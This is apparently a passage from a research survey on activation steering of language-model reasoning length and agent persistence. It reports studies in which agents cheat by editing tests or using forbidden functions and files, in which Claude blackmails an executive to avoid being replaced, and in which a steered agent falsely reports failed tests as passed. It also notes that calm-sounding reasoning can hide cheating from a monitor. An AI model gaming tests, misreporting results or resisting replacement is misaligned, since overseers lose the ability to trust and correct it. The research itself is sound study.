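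*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured the dose at which looping starts by steering models towards or away from the state they reach when reasoning ends. At doses up to 0.5, in the method's own units, fewer than 1% of responses looped, and changes in length reflected real changes in the reasoning. Above about 0.8, responses kept getting longer, but the added text was no longer useful computation.

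Failed runs also distort the measurement of length. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four ordinary instruction-following models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with a direction built from verbose and terse answers. They counted a run as failed if it fell into repetition or hadn't stopped after 2,048 tokens, and reported the median length of the remaining runs. As the dose rose from 0 to 40, Qwen2.5-7B's median grew smoothly from 203 tokens to 258. At higher doses more runs failed, until none finished. When the models were steered toward terseness, their answers got only 12% to 30% shorter before the models abruptly began to return empty answers.

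Suppose ten runs average 200 tokens without steering. With steering, six finish at an average of 260 tokens and four repeat themselves until they reach the 2,048-token limit. Excluding the four failures gives an average of 260, which looks like a modest increase and hides that 40% of the runs broke. Including them raises the average to about 975, but most of those tokens are repetition. Neither average measures how much more the model reasoned, so the failure rate has to be reported with the length. When steering is used to shorten thinking, excluding empty answers makes a collapse look like a slight reduction in length.

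Steering also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by 8 points on average where fewer than 5% of runs failed around the chosen dose and by 53 points where at least 30% failed. The highest clean dose was about 15% of the residual stream's norm for Qwen, 38% for Mistral, 50% for Gemma and 85% for Llama. Each length measurement used only about ten prompts, so these limits are rough, but the same pattern appeared in five repeated samples and at three levels of numerical precision.

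### Asking the model, or using its effort setting

Steering is only worth the trouble if it works better than simpler methods. Lin and colleagues tried one of these on the distilled 7B model, appending "Wait" when it finished so that it would look at its answer again. Three rounds of this added 5,285 tokens on average and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while a steering dose of −4 added 1,607 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When used to shorten reasoning, steering gave accuracy 8 to 11 points higher than cutting the reasoning off at the same length and demanding an answer.

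Small changes to the text can still have large effects. Starting the reasoning with the word "To" made the same model's responses 5.4 times shorter and kept 60% of its accuracy. The effect of a direct instruction depends on the model. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems in 24 tokens on average when told not to reason, while the version trained to think still wrote 575. Steering may be most useful for controlling length in models like the latter, where training has made reasoning hard to switch off by request. For behaviours in general, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting.

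Laboratories also train effort settings into their models. The open GPT-OSS models, for example, have low, medium and high settings. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes these as changing the length budget for the reasoning. A trained setting is a harder baseline for steering to beat than a prompt, because the model has been trained to use the extra tokens. None of the main steering experiments above included a trained effort setting.

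Unlike the length directions, these settings have been tested on agents. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), agents run experiments and estimate a range for the result, and score well if the range is narrow and contains the true value. On tasks that the researchers class as "physics-wrong", Claude Fable 5.2's score was 12 times worse at low effort than at its default setting, and 5.5 times worse at medium. More effort doesn't always help. In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents play League of Legends in real time, where responding slowly is a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, and took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low.

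Effort settings can also change what an agent uses its reasoning for. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning and actions into types at each effort setting. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and a larger share on finding information, interpreting results, checking and recovering from errors. A steering direction that only delayed the end of the reasoning would produce more tokens without changing these shares.

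## Can a persistence direction make an agent keep going?

The most direct attempt so far failed. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built a direction for persistence, but agents steered with it took fewer turns. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and a direction for how badly a task is going has changed persistence in another model. The result is therefore evidence against this particular direction, but only weak evidence against steering for persistence in general.

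### From prompts to a vector

Yap used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The study covered five traits: autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap divided each trait into three parts. For persistence these were willingness to retry, varying the strategy, and reluctance to escalate the problem to someone else.

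Yap started with 1,520 pairs of prompts, about 300 per trait. One prompt in each pair was meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. For each prompt, Yap recorded the residual stream at the last token, at nine points in the model. A separate SAE for each point converted the recordings from that point into lists of features. For each trait, Yap kept the SAE whose features differed most consistently between the two kinds of prompt. For persistence, that was the SAE at layer 23 of 40.

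Yap then trained a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from these features. The probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it gave each feature a weight w. The part of the SAE called the decoder stores each feature's direction d. Multiplying each direction by its weight and adding them up gives the steering vector:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

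Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the probe gives them weights of 3 and −1. Then v = (3, −1, 7).

Yap adds the vector v to the residual stream instead of turning up features inside the SAE. The SAE at layer 23 keeps only the 64 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so boosting a weak feature may do nothing, while a vector in the residual stream works at any dose. Doses in this study are measured in multiples of v.

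The persistence probe was the weakest of the five. Its R² on held-out pairs (the share of the variation in the labels it explained) was 0.561, compared with 0.865 for the autonomy probe.

### What the steered agents did

Yap tested the vectors on 50 scenarios in which the agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The tools returned prepared results, and each run lasted up to five turns. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. To account for the 35 comparisons, Yap required a p-value below 0.0014 instead of the usual 0.05.

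Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions asking the user for help, and 38% of its runs contained no tool calls.

Adding the autonomy vector at every token, at a dose of 2, reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls had a Cohen's d of 1.01, meaning the averages differed by about one standard deviation. At a dose of 5, the agent stopped calling tools altogether.

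No dose of the persistence vector made the agent do significantly more for itself. In the best condition, a dose of 1, questions to the user fell somewhat (d = −0.45), but the p-value of 0.056 was far above the significance threshold. At higher doses questions fell further, and the agent didn't replace them with other actions. At a dose of 2, the number of turns, Yap's measure of persistence, fell (d = −0.52), while acting without asking the user rose sharply (d = 1.29).

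Yap's measure counts any run without a question as autonomous, even if the agent called no tools, so that last figure may overstate the gain in independence. For example, the effect would be 1.29 if the share of runs without a question rose from 54% to 100%, whether the agent was working or idle. The agent was probably idle in many of these runs, since turns fell and other tool calls hardly rose.

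It's also possible that the vector affected one part of the trait, reluctance to escalate, which should make an agent ask fewer questions. But the risk-calibration vector, which Yap built for a different purpose, had almost identical effects. In the condition Yap reports for it, 70% of runs contained no tool call.

### One agency axis, or one fragile habit?

These are the effects of all five vectors at a dose of 2, as values of d. "Risky calls" is the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files.

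| Vector | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Turns | Risky calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the agent ask the user less often. Yap concludes that they mainly shift a single "agency axis", the disposition to act independently rather than defer to the user.

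This axis isn't a single direction in the residual stream. The five vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, although most of them also act at different layers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect if the model's decision depends on many things at once. Suppose the stream has only three numbers, and the model acts if their sum is more than 10 and otherwise asks the user. At (3, 3, 3) the sum is 9, so it asks. Adding either (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0) raises the sum to 11, so it acts, even though those two vectors are orthogonal.

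The measures probably make the axis look stronger than it is, because they overlap. The table omits Yap's fifth measure, deference, because it is the autonomy measure with the sign reversed. Yap acknowledges this overlap and relies on the tool-use and risk measures as separate evidence. But Yap counts questions to the user as tool calls when calculating the risky share, so an agent that replaces a question with a piece of code scores higher on tool use, risk and autonomy.

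A simpler explanation is that this agent asked the user out of habit, and that most large disturbances would break the habit. The deference result supports this, because adding that vector should presumably have made the agent defer more, but it asked less. Yap ran no control with random vectors of the same size, so the experiment can't show how much any disturbance that large would reduce asking. Disturbance alone doesn't explain the autonomy result well, though, because the autonomy and tool-use vectors favored different tools. The autonomy vector at a dose of 2 raised code execution from 0% to 48% of the agent's tool calls, while the tool-use vector at a dose of 3 produced mostly web searches (88%). The disturbance explanation fits the persistence and risk calibration results well.

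### Could this test have detected persistence?

With only 50 runs per condition, the strict threshold makes all but large effects hard to detect. A p-value of 0.0014 corresponds to a difference of 3.19 standard errors, and detecting a true effect 80% of the time takes another 0.84. The standard error of d is about √(2/50), or 0.2, so the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect was:

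d ≈ (3.19 + 0.84) × 0.2 ≈ 0.81

The autonomy effect was larger than this. A true effect of 0.5 on persistence would have passed the threshold only about a quarter of the time. Yap used the same 50 scenarios in every condition but compared the groups with an unpaired test. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive. Low power could explain why Yap found no increase in turns, but it's a less convincing explanation for the decrease.

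Five turns also give an agent little opportunity to show persistence. In ImpasseBench, agents needed more than five steps on average just to establish that they were blocked, so many of Yap's runs would have ended before the agent had failed repeatedly. A question to the user also counts as a turn, just like a retry of a failed command, so a vector that only suppressed questions could shorten runs without making the agent give up sooner.

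Some models may already express these traits about as strongly as the measures can record. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two open models and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Each of the nine "agentic" traits, including autonomous, resourceful and goal-oriented, averaged at least 70 without steering. The highest dose added an average of 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in GPT-OSS-20B. But the scores were for single written answers about how to handle a task, and a model that describes a resourceful agent may not behave like one. When a trait is already near its ceiling, subtracting the vector should be more informative than adding it, but both studies tested only positive doses.

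### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness had almost the same R² (0.795 and 0.792), used the same SAE at the same layer, and gave vectors of similar length. At a dose of 3, the tool-use vector raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 4.00 per run. Yap reports that the risk-calibration vector only suppressed behaviour, and concludes that the risk probe found a pattern that accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it.

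The contrast is weaker than it looks. Tool calls rose more than thirteenfold, but d was only 0.39, so the runs must have varied greatly, and a few with very many searches probably account for much of the average. Yap also gives the risk vector's best effect on other tool calls as 0.00, but the table of effects at a dose of 2 gives 0.26, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector. With 50 runs per condition, the difference between 0.26 and 0.62 could be chance.

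Better evidence comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They compared a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Σ measures how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. Increasing λ reduces the effect of this variation on w, and when λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w gives less weight to the entries that vary a lot within a class, which usually makes it a better probe.

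For example, suppose the two classes differ by 1 in each of two entries, and the variance within each class is 1 for the first entry and 9 for the second. The difference of averages is (1, 1), but the fully adjusted direction is (1, 1/9). Relying mostly on the first entry makes a probe more accurate, because that entry is less noisy. But steering along the adjusted direction moves the second entry only a ninth as much as the first, even though the concept involves both equally.

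Sadeghi and Becker tested steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects on unrelated text, so that none could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of averages than the best probes were. An intermediate direction sometimes steered sentiment more strongly than the plain difference did.

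This may partly explain Yap's failure. Ridge regression on two classes makes the same kind of adjustment, and Yap chose the ridge penalty that made the probe best at predicting held-out labels. Yap didn't test a plain difference of averages, so it's unknown whether one would have worked better for persistence.

Yap may also have steered at the wrong layers. Yap chose layers by how well their features separated the prompts, which tests whether information can be read from a layer but not whether steering there works. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's own output step to its middle layers to see whether they already pointed towards the right next word. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, this predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a trained nonlinear probe could recover all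 five kinds of answer tested, but steering worked only in later layers. Billa's test needs a single-word answer, though, and an agent can express "try again" in many ways.

### Other ways to stop an agent settling too early

Steering had more success in an older experiment on one component of persistence, the willingness to try something else. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) gave Mixtral-8x7B two buttons that gave random rewards and told it to maximise its total reward over many rounds. The agent usually settled on one button after a few rounds, even when both had the same average reward. Sampling tokens more randomly didn't help.

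To build a direction, the researchers recorded the activations z just before each decision. They also sampled 25 responses at that point to measure the entropy h of the agent's choice, which is highest when it picks each button half the time. The direction is a weighted average:

u = (1/Z) Σ h (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over the same run, and Z is the sum of the entropies. Weighting by entropy makes moments of high uncertainty count most in the average. Subtracting z̄ removes what is specific to one run's history, and Rahn and colleagues found that the method didn't work without this step.

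Adding two copies of u at layer 16 kept the agent trying both buttons for longer. In its written reasoning, words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" replaced "superior" and "reinforces". A vector with the same entries in shuffled order had no effect, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. The direction also worked when the researchers described the buttons as slot machines. But the number of rounds was fixed and no task could fail, so the experiment measured exploration but gave the agent no chance to give up.

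Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied a similar problem in agents that answer questions by searching for documents. An agent may adopt one reading of the question early and then follow it regardless of what the documents contain. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each question and compared its activations across runs at the fourth step. When the activations were more alike, the runs varied less in length (r = −0.35), largely because they had retrieved similar text. The agent could be just as committed to its reading of the question when it was wrong.

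The steering experiment covered only five questions. The direction ran from questions on which the agent's runs varied more towards questions it answered accurately and consistently. The experiment added this direction at step 4 and layer 40 with a strength of 1.5, but the paper gives no unit that would allow comparison with other papers. The variation in run length (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.31 to 0.18 on one question and from 0.27 to 0.12 on another. On the other three it stayed the same or rose slightly, and steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. This measure can't show persistence in any case, because ten runs that all quit at step 3 would have no variation.

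*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds steering directions from an agent's own record of success and failure. For each new task, the method finds the eight most similar past tasks. It then contrasts either successful runs with failed ones, or useful steps with repeated and invalid ones, and steers with the main direction of difference. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 39.6% to 56.7%. Across four benchmarks, the average score rose from 30.6 to 36.3, while a single fixed CAA direction lowered it to 22.8. A vector fitted to the task may therefore help an agent more than one general vector.

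It's unclear whether the improvement came from persistence. Zhao and colleagues measured success rates and rewards, not retries or steps. In the one example they give of a change in run length, steering shortened the run from 33 steps to 14 because the agent found a more direct route. They also broke the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, into 16 features, which another language model labelled. A feature labelled as declaring the task complete too early was active on 40% of steps in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. A feature for searching again after a failed check was active on 17% of steps in failed runs and 24% in successful ones. In the household example, the direction built from useful and bad steps suppressed the feature for declaring the task complete too early. That might reduce early stopping, but to confirm it, someone would need to count how often agents stopped early.

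### Steering while the model reads or while it writes

A steering vector can be applied while a model reads its prompt, while it generates a response, or during both phases. Yap compared these options using the autonomy vector at a dose of 2. For other tool calls, d was 1.01 with steering in both phases, 0.61 with steering only during reading, and 0.02 with steering only during generation. Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it reads the prompt, and proposes that its recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward, could preserve that decision.

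Rahn et al. and Zhao et al. both changed what agents did by adding their vectors during generation, so Yap's result isn't a general rule. The timing of the decision may explain the difference, because steering during generation can only help while the choice is still open. Rahn et al.'s agent wrote out a thought before choosing a button. In one run, the words of this thought gradually determined the choice at round 4 but no longer affected it at round 17.

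Whether a model calls a tool can be settled even earlier. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing one verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss", switched Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to replying in text. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 such pairs, at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token. Adding this vector at that one position made the model call a tool on every held-out prompt of the "discuss" type. In ongoing customer-service conversations, adding it turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of tool calls. A random vector of the same length changed 0% of the text replies and 1.5% of the tool calls.

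Steering that begins after the prompt would miss this position. Qwen3-8B also lacks the recurrent layers that Yap's explanation relies on, so an early decision doesn't require them.

Yap's null result may also be due to the dose. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set different maximum strengths for different positions, because position affects how strongly a vector acts and when the output becomes unstable. The maximum for steering every prompt token was 5 for both Gemma and Llama, while the maximum for steering every output token was 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama. Yap tested generation-only steering at doses of 1 and 2, the same as for the prompt, which may have been too weak to have an effect.

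These results suggest applying a persistence vector at a different point, when the agent has read the output of a failed test and is deciding what to do next. An agent on its sixth attempt has already made several such decisions. Gong and colleagues steered at similar points in the middle of a conversation, whereas Yap's persistence vector came from single prompts with no record of failed attempts.

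## What happens when an agent's sense that a task is going badly is turned up or down?

Turning down the sense that a task is going badly made an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B cheat less and keep submitting honest fixes for longer, while turning it up made the agent abandon honest fixes sooner. This is the clearest evidence so far that steering can change persistence, but it comes from two coding tasks, and experiments on two other models gave weaker or less specific results.

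The "sense" is a residual-stream direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues call task badness. In one run that illustrates it, GPT-OSS-20B had failed a hard programming problem 23 times. A function named zzz would have returned the answer, but the instructions told the agent to solve the problem itself. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it couldn't produce a solution, then that it needed something that would pass, and then that it might cheat by calling zzz.

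### A direction made from ordinary failures

Each model wrote its own stories for the direction, on topics from chasing a memory leak to tuning a neglected piano. In stories where the task goes well, attempts turn out roughly as the character expected and the remaining work shrinks. In stories where it goes badly, fixes break something else and the character returns to ideas that have already failed. In one of these, a programmer sees the same error for the third time. A change to the program's memory handling has stopped a crash but caused a timeout, and undoing the change doesn't fix the timeout. None of the 1,774 stories involves cheating, so the researchers didn't simply build a cheating detector.

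After subtracting the good average from the bad one, they found the main directions in which a set of neutral conversations varied and removed those directions from the vector to strip out grammar and subject matter. They chose the layer where the vector best sorted new stories into good and bad, which was layer 51 in Qwen, 16 in GPT-OSS and 40 in Gemma-4-31B. Billa's results suggest that the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it.

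When the researchers passed Qwen's vector through the model's output step, Chinese words for "attempt" and "unable" scored high, while words for "no problem" and "finished" scored low. In all three models, the reading rose with the number of reported failures.

### Before and after the cheat

The researchers then took readings from 48 ImpossibleBench runs in which Qwen cheated, 48 in which it didn't, and 20 on a solvable version of the task. They lined up the cheating runs at the first edit to a test file, and the honest runs at the turn where that edit typically came.

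The reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the norm before the agent cheated, but by only 0.2 percentage points in the honest runs. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit. In the cheating runs, the reading peaked at 6.5% just after the edit, while the agent was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone, and fell to 0.8% by the last three turns, close to the level in the solvable runs. In the honest runs, which kept failing, it ended at 5.6%.

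Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret this as pressure that builds until the agent relieves it by cheating. The readings fit that interpretation, but they fit a simpler one equally well: the tests pass once the agent has rewritten them, so there are no new failures to activate the direction.

The direction is only moderately useful as a warning signal. If we pick one cheating run and one honest run at random, the cheating run has the larger rise 77% of the time. No fixed level works as an alarm, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

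Qwen's reading also rose before it cheated in the TACO honeypot, a set of competitive programming problems that come with the zzz function. These problems can be solved honestly, so the rise isn't limited to impossible tasks. But Qwen cheated in only five runs, all on one problem.

### Steering Qwen

The researchers steered the agent by adding the vector at layer 51 to every token of the agent's own turns, and they measured the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. On one impossible task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library astropy, the unsteered agent cheated in 97% of runs. The rate fell to 83% at a dose of −0.125 and 39% at −0.25. A random vector at −0.25 left cheating at its usual rate.

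A task with 97% cheating leaves almost no room for an increase, so the researchers tested positive doses on a second astropy task, where the unsteered rate was 41%. Cheating rose to 75% at a dose of +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. The evidence for each direction of the effect therefore comes from a single task.

Steering changed how long the agent kept trying, but at doses between −0.25 and +0.25 it always recognised that no honest fix could pass. At −0.25, the runs that never cheated kept submitting honest fixes until they hit the submission limit. In the runs that still cheated, the first edit to the tests came at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. These medians understate the delay because they exclude the runs that never cheated. Those made up 61% of the steered runs, so the median over all steered runs would fall after the end of the run.

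At +0.25, the agent pointed out the contradiction just as often but turned to cheating sooner. It also wrote more about frustration and going in circles. It still cheated the same way, by editing the test and giving a reason for the edit, such as a typo.

The −0.25 dose didn't measurably damage the model's general ability. Four benchmarks tested knowledge, grade-school maths, following instructions and declining unanswerable questions. The steered model scored within two points of the unsteered model on each, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

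### An agent that can't see its failures

At stronger negative doses, cheating fell to 10% at −0.375 and 0% at −0.5. The cheating rate alone is not enough to choose a dose, though, because at −0.5 the agent repeatedly reported that the test had passed in 13 of 20 runs (65%, with a 95% interval of about 43–82%), sometimes straight after a tool result showed that it had failed.

In one reply, the agent read a line of test output in which each character stands for one result. It found the F, which marks a failure, at the position of the test it was trying to fix, and took this as confirmation that the test had passed.

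The problem had already begun at −0.375. Among runs that didn't cheat, the agent pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. Some of the fall in cheating beyond −0.25 therefore probably happened because the agent no longer registered that it had failed, and so had no reason to cheat.

Ordinary capability checks barely revealed this fault. At −0.5, the maths score fell by 5.8 points and the knowledge score by 3.7, while the other two held steady. The agent solved the unaltered version of the same task in 20 out of 20 runs, but that test can't detect the fault, because when the task is solvable, the agent is right to believe its fix has passed. To catch the fault, a check has to include failures that the agent must notice.

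Strong positive doses instead caused some requests to run past the time limit, between 4% and 13% of them at +0.375 and about 20% at +0.5. The researchers therefore treat ±0.25 as the largest dose that changes behaviour without impairing the model.

### Is the dose too large to explain ordinary cheating?

The −0.25 dose subtracts 25% of the stream's norm, roughly ten times the natural rise before a cheat, which was 2.3%. If the stream for some token has a norm of 100, its reading along the direction is about 6 just before a cheat and about 1 in a run that is going well. Subtracting 25 takes the reading from 6 to −19, far below the level of a run that is going well.

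A dose of about −0.05 would move a run from the first level to the second. The mildest dose tested on Qwen was −0.125, more than twice that. We can roughly estimate the effect of smaller changes by assuming it is proportional to the dose. On the first task, −0.125 removed 14 points of cheating, so removing the natural rise would remove about 14 × 2.3 ÷ 12.5, or 2.6 points. On the second task, +0.125 added 34 points, so the natural rise would account for about 6.

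These estimates could be too high or too low. The researchers steered at only one layer, but the natural rise appears across many of the middle and late layers, so they think their experiment understates the rise's role. However, steering acts on every token from the first turn, while the natural rise develops over several turns, which could make the experiment overstate that role. They conclude that natural variation along this direction probably explains only part of the cheating.

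One way to avoid such large pushes is to cap the reading, as Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They subtract just enough of the direction to bring a high reading p down to a threshold τ, and leave lower readings alone:

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)·v

Here v has length 1. With a threshold of 5, a reading of 6.1 would become 5 and a reading of 3.8 wouldn't change.

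These directions came from labelled examples of cheating rather than stories about failure. On ImpossibleBench tasks, Qwen3.5-27B cheated 27% of the time without steering. Capping reduced this to 3% or less, with no significant loss on the solvable versions. Small corrections can therefore be enough to reduce cheating when the direction represents cheating itself. Nobody has yet capped task badness, which would test more directly whether its natural rise contributes to cheating.

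### Where the pattern breaks

On the TACO honeypot, GPT-OSS's reading was high throughout the cheating runs instead of rising before the cheat. It was about as high in runs that failed honestly. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-OSS submits answers almost continuously with little reasoning, while Qwen reasons at length.

Steering GPT-OSS on another TACO problem at first seems to support the main result. At a dose of −0.10, cheating fell from 37 of 198 runs (19%, 95% interval about 14–25%) to 6 of 150 (4%, about 2–8%). Adding the vector at +0.05 didn't raise cheating.

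The researchers had also preregistered two random vectors as controls. One left cheating at 28 of 150 runs, but the other cut it to 1 of 146, a larger reduction than the task-badness vector achieved. By the researchers' own rule, this meant the task-badness vector's effect wasn't specific to task badness. The second random vector tripled the length of the output and raised the share of honest solutions to 60%. It seems to have made GPT-OSS think longer before acting, so the agent solved the problem and had no need to cheat. The researchers hadn't intended this change in effort, and they would have missed it if they had tested only the first random vector.

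Gemma's results were closer to Qwen's on ImpossibleBench. Its reading was higher in the 46 runs that cheated than in the 49 that failed honestly, though the gap (d = 0.67) was smaller than Qwen's. Cheating fell from 42% without steering to 31% at −0.06 and 20% at −0.12, and rose to 56% at +0.06. With only 44 to 60 runs per dose, the fall at −0.06 could easily be due to chance, but the fall at −0.12 is less likely to be (p = 0.012). Random vectors had no significant effect, and Gemma's benchmark scores stayed within three points of normal.

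The effect wasn't clear on a second test for Gemma, from a benchmark that Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CheatBench*. The agent prepares a document for a client and submits it to a reviewer that never accepts it. Each review reveals where a competitor's document is stored, and using that document counts as cheating. These are the results, with 100 runs in each condition:

| Steering | Runs that cheated | 95% interval |
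|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 26–45% |
| Task badness, −0.06 | 32% | 24–42% |
| Task badness, +0.06 | 43% | 34–53% |
| Desperation, −0.06 | 37% | 28–47% |
| Random vector | 44% | 35–54% |

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the instructions don't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, and that Gemma's reasoning shows no clear sign of treating this as wrong. They suggest that task badness drives only deliberate cheating. That is possible, but two explanations are simpler. Most of the agents that cheated opened the file after at most one rejection, so they had hardly failed yet. The negative dose was also only half the one that clearly reduced Gemma's cheating on ImpossibleBench, and with 100 runs per condition, the experiment would often miss a real change of ten points.

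### Desperation and calm in Claude

The method for building these vectors comes from an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers listed 171 emotion words, had Claude write stories in which characters experience each emotion, and derived a vector for each emotion from Claude's activations on the stories.

They then gave Claude coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task was to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first answer was correct but too slow. It noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and submitted a function that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. The reading for "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when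 Claude considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed. Qwen's task-badness reading changed in much the same way.

Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The vectors had the same effects on how often Claude chose blackmail in a test where it acted as a company's email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

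Steering also changed how Claude wrote when it cheated. When the researchers steered Claude away from calm, it wrote outbursts in capitals and asked "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Steering it toward desperation increased cheating by about as much, but in some runs the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for signs of distress in the text would have missed the cheating in those runs.

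An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor without steering. In a CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but then opened the file with its next command.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes two long failures. In the first, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading climbed as the model's attempts failed, and stayed high while the model said it was giving up but kept trying. The reading dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model then reworked that approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

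In the second, the command-line tool the model needed returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, including some to send results out as file names and through network lookups. The "frustrated" reading peaked after the first dozen or so commands had failed, while the "desperate" reading rose slowly. The "sorry" reading rose at the end, as the model drafted an apology for not being able to answer.

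Nobody steered the model in these two runs, so they don't show that desperation caused anything. But they make it harder to see desperation simply as a signal to quit. In the broken-tool run, desperation rose while the model was extremely persistent. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a more useful case, in which the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude had used much of its token budget. Claude wrote that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks.

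### Is it desperation, or the task going badly?

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared several vectors at a dose of −0.25 on the task where Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time. The mood part and the task part in this table are the two halves of the task-badness vector, each rescaled to the full vector's length.

| Vector subtracted | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
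| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

Subtracting the task-badness vector reduced cheating significantly more than subtracting the desperation vector did (p < 0.01). Subtracting nostalgia also lowered cheating by 14 points, though it has no obvious connection to failing tests. This makes an unrelated emotion a stricter control than the random vector, which had no effect. Subtracting the vectors for an impossible task and a hard task reduced cheating barely more than subtracting nostalgia did.

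The mood part is the component of the vector that lies within the span of 53 emotion vectors. It is similar to the vectors for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and points away from those for calm and content. The task part is the remainder, which is at right angles to all 53. The mood part makes up only 34% of the vector's squared length, so at a full dose of −0.25 it contributes a push of about 0.15 (√0.34 × 0.25), while the task part contributes about 0.20. But the mood part had a much stronger effect when the researchers tested the two at equal length.

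Banning emotional words from the stories therefore didn't keep emotion out of the vector. Models may associate the events of a failing task with distress even when nobody in the story expresses any. "Task badness" is a reasonable name for what the vector measures, but much of its steering effect may come from a general negative mood.

The advantage of task badness over desperation also depends on the setting. At +0.25, the two raised Qwen's cheating by similar amounts, to 87% and 83%. At −0.05, they lowered GPT-OSS's cheating to almost the same rate, about 11%. In Gemma, desperation had no effect at −0.06. At −0.12, it lowered cheating to 28%, compared with 20% for task badness.

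Negative emotions don't always make an agent behave worse. Adding frustration to an early version of Mythos Preview made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found that opposite emotions can have similar effects on success. On security challenges, adding a calm vector raised the average score by 2.1 percentage points and adding a desperation vector raised it by 2.0, although the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. The intervals for both gains included zero. Calm had raised the score by 6.4 points in the first test, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

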